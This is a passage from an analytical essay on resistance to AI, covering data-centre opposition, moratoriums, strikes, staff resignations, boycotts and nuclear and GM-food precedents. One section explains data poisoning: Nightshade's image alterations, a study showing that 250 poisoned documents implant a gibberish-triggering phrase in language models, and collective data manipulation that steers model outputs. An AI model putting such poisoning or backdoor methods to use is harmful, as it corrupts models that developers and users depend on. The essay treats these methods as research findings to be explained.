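2. Residents signed petitions, protested and spoke at public meetings. They were worried about water, air quality and costs. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that customers of the utility would end up paying for its new infrastructure.
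3. Changes to the zoning rules pushed back construction.
4. In early 2026 Natelli withdrew both applications.

So nobody formally refused the project. Natelli gave the zoning changes as its reason, and an outsider can't tell how much the protests contributed to them. Developers also have a tactical reason to withdraw. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote because a public rejection would give opponents in other counties a precedent. After withdrawing, they can apply somewhere friendlier.

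### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March. That is roughly the scale of all of 2025. The tracker, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, found 45 such projects worth $68 billion from April to June. TechSpot reports that these were more than half of the large projects it had started to follow in those months.

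Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects from July to September, up from seven in the same months of 2025. The 16 were worth an estimated $64 billion, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of them, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

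These sums cannot meaningfully be added together, and 75, 45 and 16 do not show a decline. A project that was delayed in March can be cancelled in August and so appear in both trackers, while other delayed projects will open a year late. Comparisons within one tracker are safer, but they show different trends. Data Center Watch's count fell by 40% from one quarter to the next, while Relae's more than doubled in a year. A third count, by the publication Heatmap, rose from two cancellations in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* puts the capacity of those 25 at 4.7 gigawatts or more.

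All of these counts depend on somebody's judgement that opposition was the cause, and projects such as Natelli's show how uncertain that can be. They also miss every data centre that a developer never proposed because it expected a fight. Since companies are proposing far more data centres than they used to, the number of cancellations can rise while the rate stays the same. A map in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) shows 539 planned American sites and another 181 under construction. If Relae's 16 came from a pool of about 550, opponents stopped around 3% of planned projects in three months, which would be about one in nine over a year.

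The plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to about $740 billion of spending on buildings and equipment in 2026. The contested projects' value of $130 billion is 18% of that, but the two figures measure different things. A project's value covers everything its developer hopes to spend over many years, and some of the projects would have failed anyway. The $740 billion is one year's worldwide spending by four companies, and other developers are behind many of the contested projects. If the $130 billion would have been spread evenly over five years, it comes to $26 billion a year, or 3.5% of the four companies' planned spending. If half of the projects also had no real prospect of being built, the share is less than 2%.

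Opposition groups have multiplied too. Data Center Watch found 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, in every state except Hawaii. Growth then nearly stopped, with 843 groups by the summer, perhaps because most places with a proposed data centre already had one. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese money funds the national organisations. Experts told Rogelberg that there is little evidence for this and that the opposition is organic.

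### Moratoriums

Fighting projects one by one is tiring, so opponents increasingly ask for a moratorium on all of them. Local governments passed eight moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. Davis and Olson put the total at more than 300.

Many places now block data centres before anyone has proposed building one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, blocked data centres until 2031, citing its limited water supply. Each of these councils may have feared that projects rejected by neighbouring towns would come to it instead.

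Maine almost became the first state with a statewide moratorium, but its governor vetoed the bill in April 2026. The moratorium would have blocked little construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than five megawatts of data centres planned in the whole state, a fiftieth of what Natelli had wanted to build on one site.

New York went further. On 4 June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office thought the bill was complex and needed more work, the Associated Press (2026) reported, so on 14 July she signed an executive order instead. It covers data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. State officials must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for up to a year while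 another agency studies the likely effects, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

In May, developers were seeking to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that the order, the first statewide moratorium, has delayed just under one gigawatt. It expects the American industry to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, so the delay amounts to less than 2% of that year's expected growth. New York had not attracted the largest data centres even before the order.

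In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for large data centres and ordered an audit, which is adding months to projects there. He did not present this as a ban, and it may partly help the industry by clearing out weak applications. In April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the most electricity that Texas has ever used at once. SemiAnalysis considers 311 of those gigawatts "phantom" demand.

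### Forty out of forty-one

On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the developers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election site Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five were full bans, 12 were partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine, where the statewide bill had failed. Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. Developers won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews. Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

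The 46 wins in 47 did not come from typical towns, because a measure tends to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised or a project is already controversial. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Still, 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the results there don't seem to reflect only a few angry towns.

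In Congress, support for a national moratorium grew quickly from a low base. On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration as a House committee prepared to vote on data centre energy legislation. By the end of the month, Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, was threatening a moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The Democrats won the House, and on 17 November leading and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium (News From The States, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*).

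Their bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would stop construction until Congress passes federal rules on AI (WHYN, *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers*, 2026). Most towns are asking for something different. A county that objects to the noise wants the building to be quieter or somewhere else, whereas the bill would use the buildings as leverage to get rules for the technology inside them. It has little chance of becoming law soon. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the same committee until January, still firmly opposes it (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). President Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

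### Arrests

On 6 November, three days after the American votes, protesters broke into a construction site in Amsterdam where a developer is building a data centre for Microsoft to lease. Some climbed a crane and set off flares. Police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing (Corder and Naishadham, 2026, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, Associated Press). Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* adds that police alleged vandalism and found items they suspected protesters had stolen from the site. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful acts.

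The climate group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organised the protest, and Extinction Rebellion joined in. *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) also describes pro-Palestinian activists on the site, who were angry that Microsoft had sold software to the Israeli military. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas said the building would be used for "AI slop", warfare and surveillance, and that "Nobody needs it." The protest was part of two days of action in 15 European countries. Turnout varied a lot, and outside Berlin only a dozen people came. Police were clearing the Amsterdam site by late afternoon, so the occupation probably delayed construction by a few days at most.

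Americans have mostly been arrested in smaller numbers and for tamer behaviour. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least 37 arrests by early August, fewer than a quarter of the number in Amsterdam on one day. Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager in Indiana, was one of those arrested. He refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting in Hobart about an Amazon data centre, and police arrested him as they removed him. A few other opponents have turned to threats and even gunfire. So far, the petitions, hearings and votes have stopped far more construction than the break-ins have.

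### Less computing power, or the same amount elsewhere?

If a developer blocked in one county builds the data centre in another, residents who didn't want it next door get everything they wanted, while people who fear superintelligence gain at most a delay. The counts of blocked projects don't include what developers build afterwards, so they can't be used to tell relocated projects from abandoned ones.

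Knuhtsen and colleagues think that most of the planned computing power still gets built. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America, and by under 5% for those that others build and lease out. The firm found that opponents mostly stop projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. Large companies hold land in several places and switch between them. Knuhtsen and colleagues were replying to an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition.

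SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and the industry, so it has a motive to disparage free ones, though it would also lose customers if its own were badly wrong. The bigger weakness is that a forecast for 2026 would barely change even if the opposition were working well. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to a working data centre, so a town that refuses a project in 2026 removes capacity that would have opened in 2028 or later.

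Opponents have seriously delayed at least one real, well-funded project. Project Jupiter is a $165 billion campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Its developers planned two gas power plants on the site, each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators postponed their decision and ordered a hearing. The state also refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in April, but these need the same pipeline, and in May federal officials opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029.

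Even here, the delay depended on a pipeline, a pollution limit and a hostile state land office as well as angry residents. But delay is expensive, and Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the costs.

Whether blocking eventually reduces the total depends on how many other sites are available. Suppose a company prepares three sites for each data centre it needs, and opponents have the same independent chance of blocking each one. If that chance is 20%, the company loses all three less than 1% of the time. At 50% it loses them 12.5% of the time, and at 80% slightly more than half the time. Local campaigns may therefore seem to have no effect for years and then quickly start to matter. The chances aren't actually independent, since a statewide law can block all three sites at once, and a national one would leave only foreign sites. OpenAI is already a partner in a very large data centre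 in Abu Dhabi, where residents can't vote the project down.

Even a real reduction in computing power might cause only a short delay. If the industry's computing power doubles every year, permanently losing 5% of it sets the industry back by less than four weeks, and losing 20% sets it back by about four months. Campaigners who want a delay of years would have to stop most new construction, or combine local refusals with a limit on how companies use the data centres they already have.

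### Would a cleaner project satisfy people?

Many opponents object to data centres' use of water and energy, and companies can address these objections. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases back to the city for $10 a year. Meta has agreed to pay for new power plants to supply one of its sites, so that other customers don't have to.

Many voters seem willing to accept a data centre on some terms. The 12 partial bans in November outnumbered the five full ones, and several applied only to large data centres. Conneaut and Defiance in Ohio banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Perry, also in Ohio, asked only that developers who want certain tax breaks give financial guarantees. But frontier AI developers want very large sites, so for them a ban on large data centres is close to a full ban.

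Solving one complaint can also make another worse. Cooling systems that recirculate their water use much less of it but often need more electricity. A company that generates its own power puts less pressure on household bills, but if it burns gas, as Oracle planned to, its neighbours have to breathe the fumes. Engineering can't resolve some objections. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that Republicans often complain about secrecy, property values and the changing identity of their area. A company can address the secrecy by publishing its plans, but six 70-foot buildings will still change the look of a farming area.

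From this evidence, I think offers on water and bills could win over a substantial minority of opponents, enough to change close votes, but would have no effect on people like Timmer. A town that voted twice on the same site, before and after the developer improved its offer, would test this much better than any poll.

### The nuclear precedent

Opponents of nuclear power also fought over particular sites, and at first sight they won. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled close to half of them, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978.

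The dates suggest that the American nuclear industry declined mainly for financial reasons. Orders for new reactors collapsed after 1974, before the largest protests and five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, while interest rates and building costs were rising. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cancelled eight reactors between 1982 and 1984, mainly because its customers needed much less electricity than it had forecast. France had huge protests too, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977. But the French state controlled the utility, built standard designs and gave local people little power to refuse. By 1990, reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

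Protest did more where opponents held a legal veto. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear reactor, and it never ran. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant needed an evacuation plan before it could operate. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no plan would work and refused to take part, with support from New York's governor. The owner had spent more than $5 billion, and in 1989 it agreed to close the plant, which had never sold power commercially. Police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977, but one of its two planned reactors still opened in 1990.

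Protest and cost are hard to separate completely, because delay adds to the cost. A utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest owes another $200 million for every year its reactor stands idle. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988, two years before the reactor opened.

The utilities of the 1970s were short of money and needed the reactors less and less, so delay gave them another reason to cancel them. They also had to build within reach of their own customers. AI companies have plenty of demand and can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so when one town refuses them, they have good reason to try the next. If investors lost interest in AI, the same protests would probably stop many more data centres, and the protesters might get credit for cancellations that would have happened anyway.

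## Refusal by workers, researchers, artists and users

A town can turn away a data centre only if a developer wants to build one there, but many other people already give AI companies something they need. Researchers supply ideas, artists and writers supply training data, and customers supply money. Employers who would like to replace their staff with AI still need those staff in the meantime. Any of these people can withhold what they provide, and the harm to the company or employer depends mostly on how soon it can find a replacement.

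### Strikes and contracts

Workers who have already lost their jobs to AI have no labour to withhold, so strikes over AI come from people who are still employed. The best known is the 148-day strike of 2023 by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers. WGA's *What We Won* compares the union's demands with the studios' offer and the final agreement:

| Writers' demand | Studios' offer in May | Agreement in September |
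|---|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Annual meetings about technology | AI isn't a writer, and studios can't make writers use it |
| AI text can't be source material | The same meetings | AI text isn't source material, and studios must disclose any they give to writers |
| Studios can't train AI on writers' scripts | The same meetings | No ban, but the union may still argue that training is illegal |

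The rule about source material protects writers' pay. Writers earn less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without the rule a studio could have generated a poor draft with AI and hired someone cheaply to fix it. The union also won minimum numbers of writers for most series, such as five for a season of seven to twelve episodes, and this may protect more jobs than the AI clauses do. The union estimated that the whole deal was worth $233 million a year. It had asked for $429 million and the studios had offered $86 million, so the writers got about 43% of the difference. They might have won less without the actors, who went on strike in July and shut down most filming.

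The writers' next contract, from May 2026, adds little on training. Studios must now tell the union in writing when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, and the union may ask to discuss payment but can't veto the licence. Film and television actors settled without a strike. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90% of those who voted approved the deal, but only about 19% of members voted. A studio that wants a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play must first bargain with the union, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers.

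After an 11-month strike, video game performers won the right in 2025 to suspend consent to the use of their digital replicas during a strike, so companies can't use the replicas to replace strikers.

Other unions have mostly won AI terms as part of disputes about pay:

- New York nurses won a 12% raise along with AI safeguards (Marcelo and Peltz (2026), *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). The last of them went back to work after 41 days, and WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) describes their contract as the first with protections against AI.
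- Journalists at the Bellingham Herald in Washington state won AI protections and raises of 7.2% to 15.5% over three years after a one-day strike. One reporter called the AI terms "pretty good" and the deal "a rough compromise" (Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026)).
- The NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI terms, its president told Axios for *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Politico's reporters used theirs to force the company into arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that it had broken the contract by introducing AI tools without proper notice or human oversight.

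Employers can reject a union's proposals on AI, as Harvard did with a proposed AI clause. Under the *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university may use AI "in its sole discretion" and the union may raise concerns at a committee. Nearly 90% of American workers have no union to make such a proposal. Agreements on AI are uncommon even in Europe, where unions are stronger. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, cites a 2024 survey of service-sector unions in which only 20% had an agreement that addressed AI.

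American dockworkers have done better than any of these groups, although their dispute was about automation in general. About 45,000 of them closed the East and Gulf coast ports for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs until 2030, forbids fully automated terminals and gives them a 62% raise. Ports are a chokepoint for the whole economy, and chatbots cannot do the physical work of moving cargo.

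Nearly all these strikes withheld labour from companies that use AI, and none of the contracts requires a frontier developer to slow down. Such contracts could shrink the market for AI a little if many employers had to sign them. Data labellers, who prepare and check training material, contribute more directly to AI development. Computer Weekly reports that 339 Kenyan data workers founded an association in February 2025. But developers can buy this work in several other countries, so a strike in Kenya alone would probably not delay them for long.

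### Revolts by AI staff

In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to leave "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

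The revolt changed what Google did, but Maven carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Staff have also lost some of their power since. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that scarce skills still give AI researchers bargaining power, but acknowledges that large AI companies now seem to do more military work with less resistance from their staff.

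The largest collective statement by AI staff so far is much gentler than the Maven letter. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day, 28 July. The signers include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

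The 2026 letter was hardly a revolt, since many of the bosses signed it. The Maven letter asked an employer to end a particular contract, which it could do alone. The 2026 letter asks a government to help create an option to slow down, on the grounds that any company slowing down alone would lose too much. No signer promised to stop work if the government did nothing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The letter made it easier for other employees to express their worries publicly, and Amodei went further in September by calling for an actual slowdown.

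Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, Digital Market Reports wrote. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

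### Leave or stay?

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people who are unhappy with an organisation choose between leaving and complaining from inside. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who might leave, but the people who care most are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain.

The first argument for leaving is that few people can do frontier research, and companies pay them enormous sums, so each departure harms the company. Resigning also makes a warning more believable, because the person gives up money to make it. Coxon's resignation helped to bring tens of thousands of people to PauseAI, which an internal memo would not have done. And a safety researcher who stays may help a company release a dangerous product by making the company look responsible.

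When an employee resigns in protest, however, the company may fill the job with someone who worries less. If every cautious employee leaves, less cautious ones will make the decisions. Those who leave can also no longer see unreleased systems, and the public loses potential whistleblowers. An employee can resign only once, but one who stays can keep objecting.

Past departures support both sides. In 2021 several senior staff who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Their exit may have produced a more careful company, but it also added another frontier developer, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 worked better. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing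 them and let former employees keep their shares.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. This was the most powerful threat to leave an AI company, but its aim was to reinstate Altman, not to slow AI down. It worked because almost all the employees acted together and had somewhere to go. People who want to stop frontier AI altogether can't treat Microsoft as an alternative, so they would give up more by leaving.

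Whether someone should resign depends largely on their job. Someone whose work makes models more capable gives up little influence over safety by leaving, and the company loses work it needs. Bengio's advice looks right for that person, provided they don't join a competitor. Someone who can delay a release has more reason to stay, as long as managers accept their decisions. Robinson's job was a harder case, because outsiders need good safety reports but may take false comfort from them. In any job, a hundred people would probably achieve more by publicly setting the same conditions for staying than by leaving one by one.

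### Withheld and altered data

AI companies have trained their models on the work of artists and writers, mostly without asking them. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, distinguishes data strikes, in which people delete or withhold their work, from data poisoning, in which they share misleading material so that a model learns the wrong thing. Fan fiction writers have tried both, taking stories offline and deliberately writing sexual ones that a developer would not want.

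Many website owners now withhold data from AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit led by Shayne Longpre, examined one large training collection and found that in about a year website owners had put more than a quarter of the data from its most important sources off limits to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. These restrictions are only requests, and some crawlers ignore them. Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of websites, therefore began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. A default helps collective action because website owners join without doing anything. Other owners use "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of worthless pages.

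Losing data at random has little effect on a model. In the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022, the part of a language model's error that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to D^−0.28, where D is the amount of text. That part of the error would grow by about 3% if people withheld a tenth of the text, and by about 21% if they withheld half. The loss would be worse if only the best writers withheld their work, and losing a specialist archive with no equivalent elsewhere could considerably weaken a model's knowledge of one subject. But developers keep whatever they collected before the strike, and they can reuse it, buy licences and generate more data with other models.

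Poisoning aims to do more damage with less data. The best-known tool is Nightshade, developed by a group at the University of Chicago. It changes an image slightly so that people see the same picture, but a model trained on it learns to associate it with something else. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's output for a single concept, such as a dog. The designers wanted to make training on unlicensed images risky enough that companies would pay for licensed ones.

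Developers can counter poisoning, though. In 2025 researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States published LightShed, a system that detected images altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could remove most of the alterations. An artist can't update pictures that a company has already copied, but the company can clean them later with a better tool. Poisoning will therefore probably protect a picture for a limited time at best.

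Large language models remain vulnerable in a narrower way. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. About as many were needed for a model with 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as for one with 13 billion. This undermines the assumption that large models are safe because each document is such a small part of their data. But a poisoned model fails only after an obscure phrase and otherwise works normally, so the attack does little to discourage training.

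Lawsuits have cost AI companies more than any of these tools have. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies of their work. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the company remained free to do that.

### How small a group can steer a model

A group can also use its data to get better treatment from a model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group must be. Suppose a company trains a model to sort people's data into categories, and a group wants the model to link an unusual mark with a category the group prefers. Members add the mark to their own data and label that data with the preferred category.

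Let α be the group's share of the data, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the share of ordinary data that already looks like marked data. The group's success S(α) is the chance that the trained model puts a newly marked item in the chosen category. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change the things they predict, gives the result for a model that learns its data perfectly:

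S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

A perfect model gives a marked item the group's label whenever the group's examples of that kind of item outnumber the ordinary ones, so the group can fail only on the other kinds. Ordinary examples that look marked make up (1 − α)ξ of all the data and the group's examples make up α, so the share of cases on which the group fails is at most (1 − α)ξ/α.

A rare mark helps the group more than many extra members would. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 freelancers, 500 join the group, so α is 0.005. If one ordinary profile in 10,000 already carries the mark, ξ is 0.0001 and the group fails at most 199 × 0.0001, or about 2%, of the time. It therefore succeeds at least 98% of the time with half a percent of the data. If one ordinary profile in 1,000 carries the mark, the guarantee falls to about 80%. If one in 200 does, it falls to 0.5%, though the group might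 still do better in practice.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelance platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict each person's computing skills. A group that could change both the CVs and their labels controlled the predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs. Real freelancers usually can't change the labels. A group that could change only the text needed about 10% of the CVs in the chosen category, and it could get the skill onto the model's list of predicted skills but not reliably into first place.

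Later tests have found that groups can interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded almost every time alone could have its success rate fall to about 25% when another group acted on the same model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines a privacy technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person, which also makes it harder for a small group to influence the model. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

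Free riders are a problem here as well. Suppose each person who takes part gives up c, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A person gains by joining only if S(α) > c / (1 − γ). If participants give up a tenth of the value of complete success and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the group succeeds more than half the time. If outsiders get the full benefit, nobody ever has a selfish reason to join. Couriers who want higher pay from an app could limit the benefit to members by keeping their mark secret, but opponents of superintelligence cannot keep outsiders from benefiting.

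The theory also concerns steering a model that the company keeps using. Freelancers who make themselves look better to a hiring algorithm gain a real benefit, but they don't slow down AI, and the company may not notice.

### Boycotts and bans

Customers could hurt AI companies most directly, since they provide the money. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day. Within days OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance to its contract, though customers were only partly responsible, since some of its own staff had also objected. Many customers switched to Anthropic's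 Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so the boycott benefited another frontier developer.

Boycotts of companies that use AI have had modest effects. The language-learning company Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users deleted the app, and its chief executive later acknowledged that the reaction had slowed growth. But Duolingo still had 40% more daily users that spring than a year earlier.

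Boycotters are easy to overcount. Computer Weekly describes the users of more than a billion Windows devices as refusing to upgrade to Windows 11, which has built-in AI. But Dell estimated in late 2025 that about half of the roughly one billion PCs still on older versions couldn't run Windows 11, and many other people put off upgrades out of habit.

Some websites and publishers ban AI-made work. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. The ban may have protected the quality of the answers, but it couldn't stop people from asking ChatGPT instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Bans help places where people want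 human work, such as poetry magazines, but do very little to reduce demand for AI elsewhere.

A company may drop an AI project for reasons other than opposition. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems and found that the causes are often unrelated to ethics. The causes they list include resistance from staff and users, as well as poor data, high costs and models that don't work well enough. A boycott probably has its best chance against a product that is already struggling.

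### How European shoppers kept out GM food

European shoppers once kept a new technology out of their supermarkets. In 1996 two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold about 1.8 million cans. Then public opinion turned against GM food. Officials had wrongly assured people that "mad cow" disease was no danger to them, and British newspapers were still covering the disease heavily. In August 1998 a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists strongly criticised his experiment, but sales of the purée collapsed.

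The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed in 1999. Within weeks, Unilever and Nestlé began removing them from their British products. European governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1999 to 2004, and since then the law has required GM labels, which few food companies want on their products.

Shoppers didn't need a long boycott of genetically modified food, because a handful of supermarkets controlled what most people could buy. Each chain feared losing customers to the others and could switch cheaply to ordinary soya and tomatoes, which were easy to get. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro credit activists who understood this and pressured the retailers. Shoppers also gave up very little by refusing the food, since its only benefit to them was a slightly lower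 price.

AI differs on most of these points. Half of Americans told Ipsos that AI was good for them personally, and no supermarket has to stock a chatbot for people to use it. A phone maker or an app store could refuse to carry chatbots, but these companies sell AI too. The comparison works better for particular products, such as AI-written novels. A publisher that loses readers over them can go back to human authors, much as Sainsbury's could go back to ordinary tomatoes.

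Even the campaign against GM food succeeded only locally. Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM, to feed animals whose meat needs no GM label. Worldwide, farmers planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops in 2019, up from under two million in 1996. If people in one region rejected AI just as firmly, developers would lose a valuable market but would keep training models for everyone else.

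### Why refusal gets weaker

Better AI makes many refusals easier to ignore. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day. If AI can do 60% of the strikers' work well enough to keep customers, the cost falls to $400,000 a day and the company can hold out two and a half times as long. Hollywood's writers went on strike when no studio could replace them with a chatbot, but that may have changed by the time their current contract ends in 2030. Workers might also lose their political power, which is a larger question.

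Withdrawing work, money or labour has less effect on models that anyone can download. Computer Weekly presents these models as a way for citizens to take some control from the largest companies, but an artist can't take a drawing back from a model that is already on thousands of computers. Subscribers can't reduce a model's income by cancelling if it has none, and the model remains available after staff resign from the company that made it.

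AI that does AI research could weaken researchers' leverage over their employers. If people do all of a company's research and a tenth of them leave, the company loses about a tenth of its research capacity. If AI does four-fifths of the work, the same walkout reduces capacity by about 2%, unless the people who leave are the ones who direct the AI. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research. Employees who plan to make their work conditional on safety therefore have a reason to do so soon, while their employers still need them.

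## Sabotage and violence

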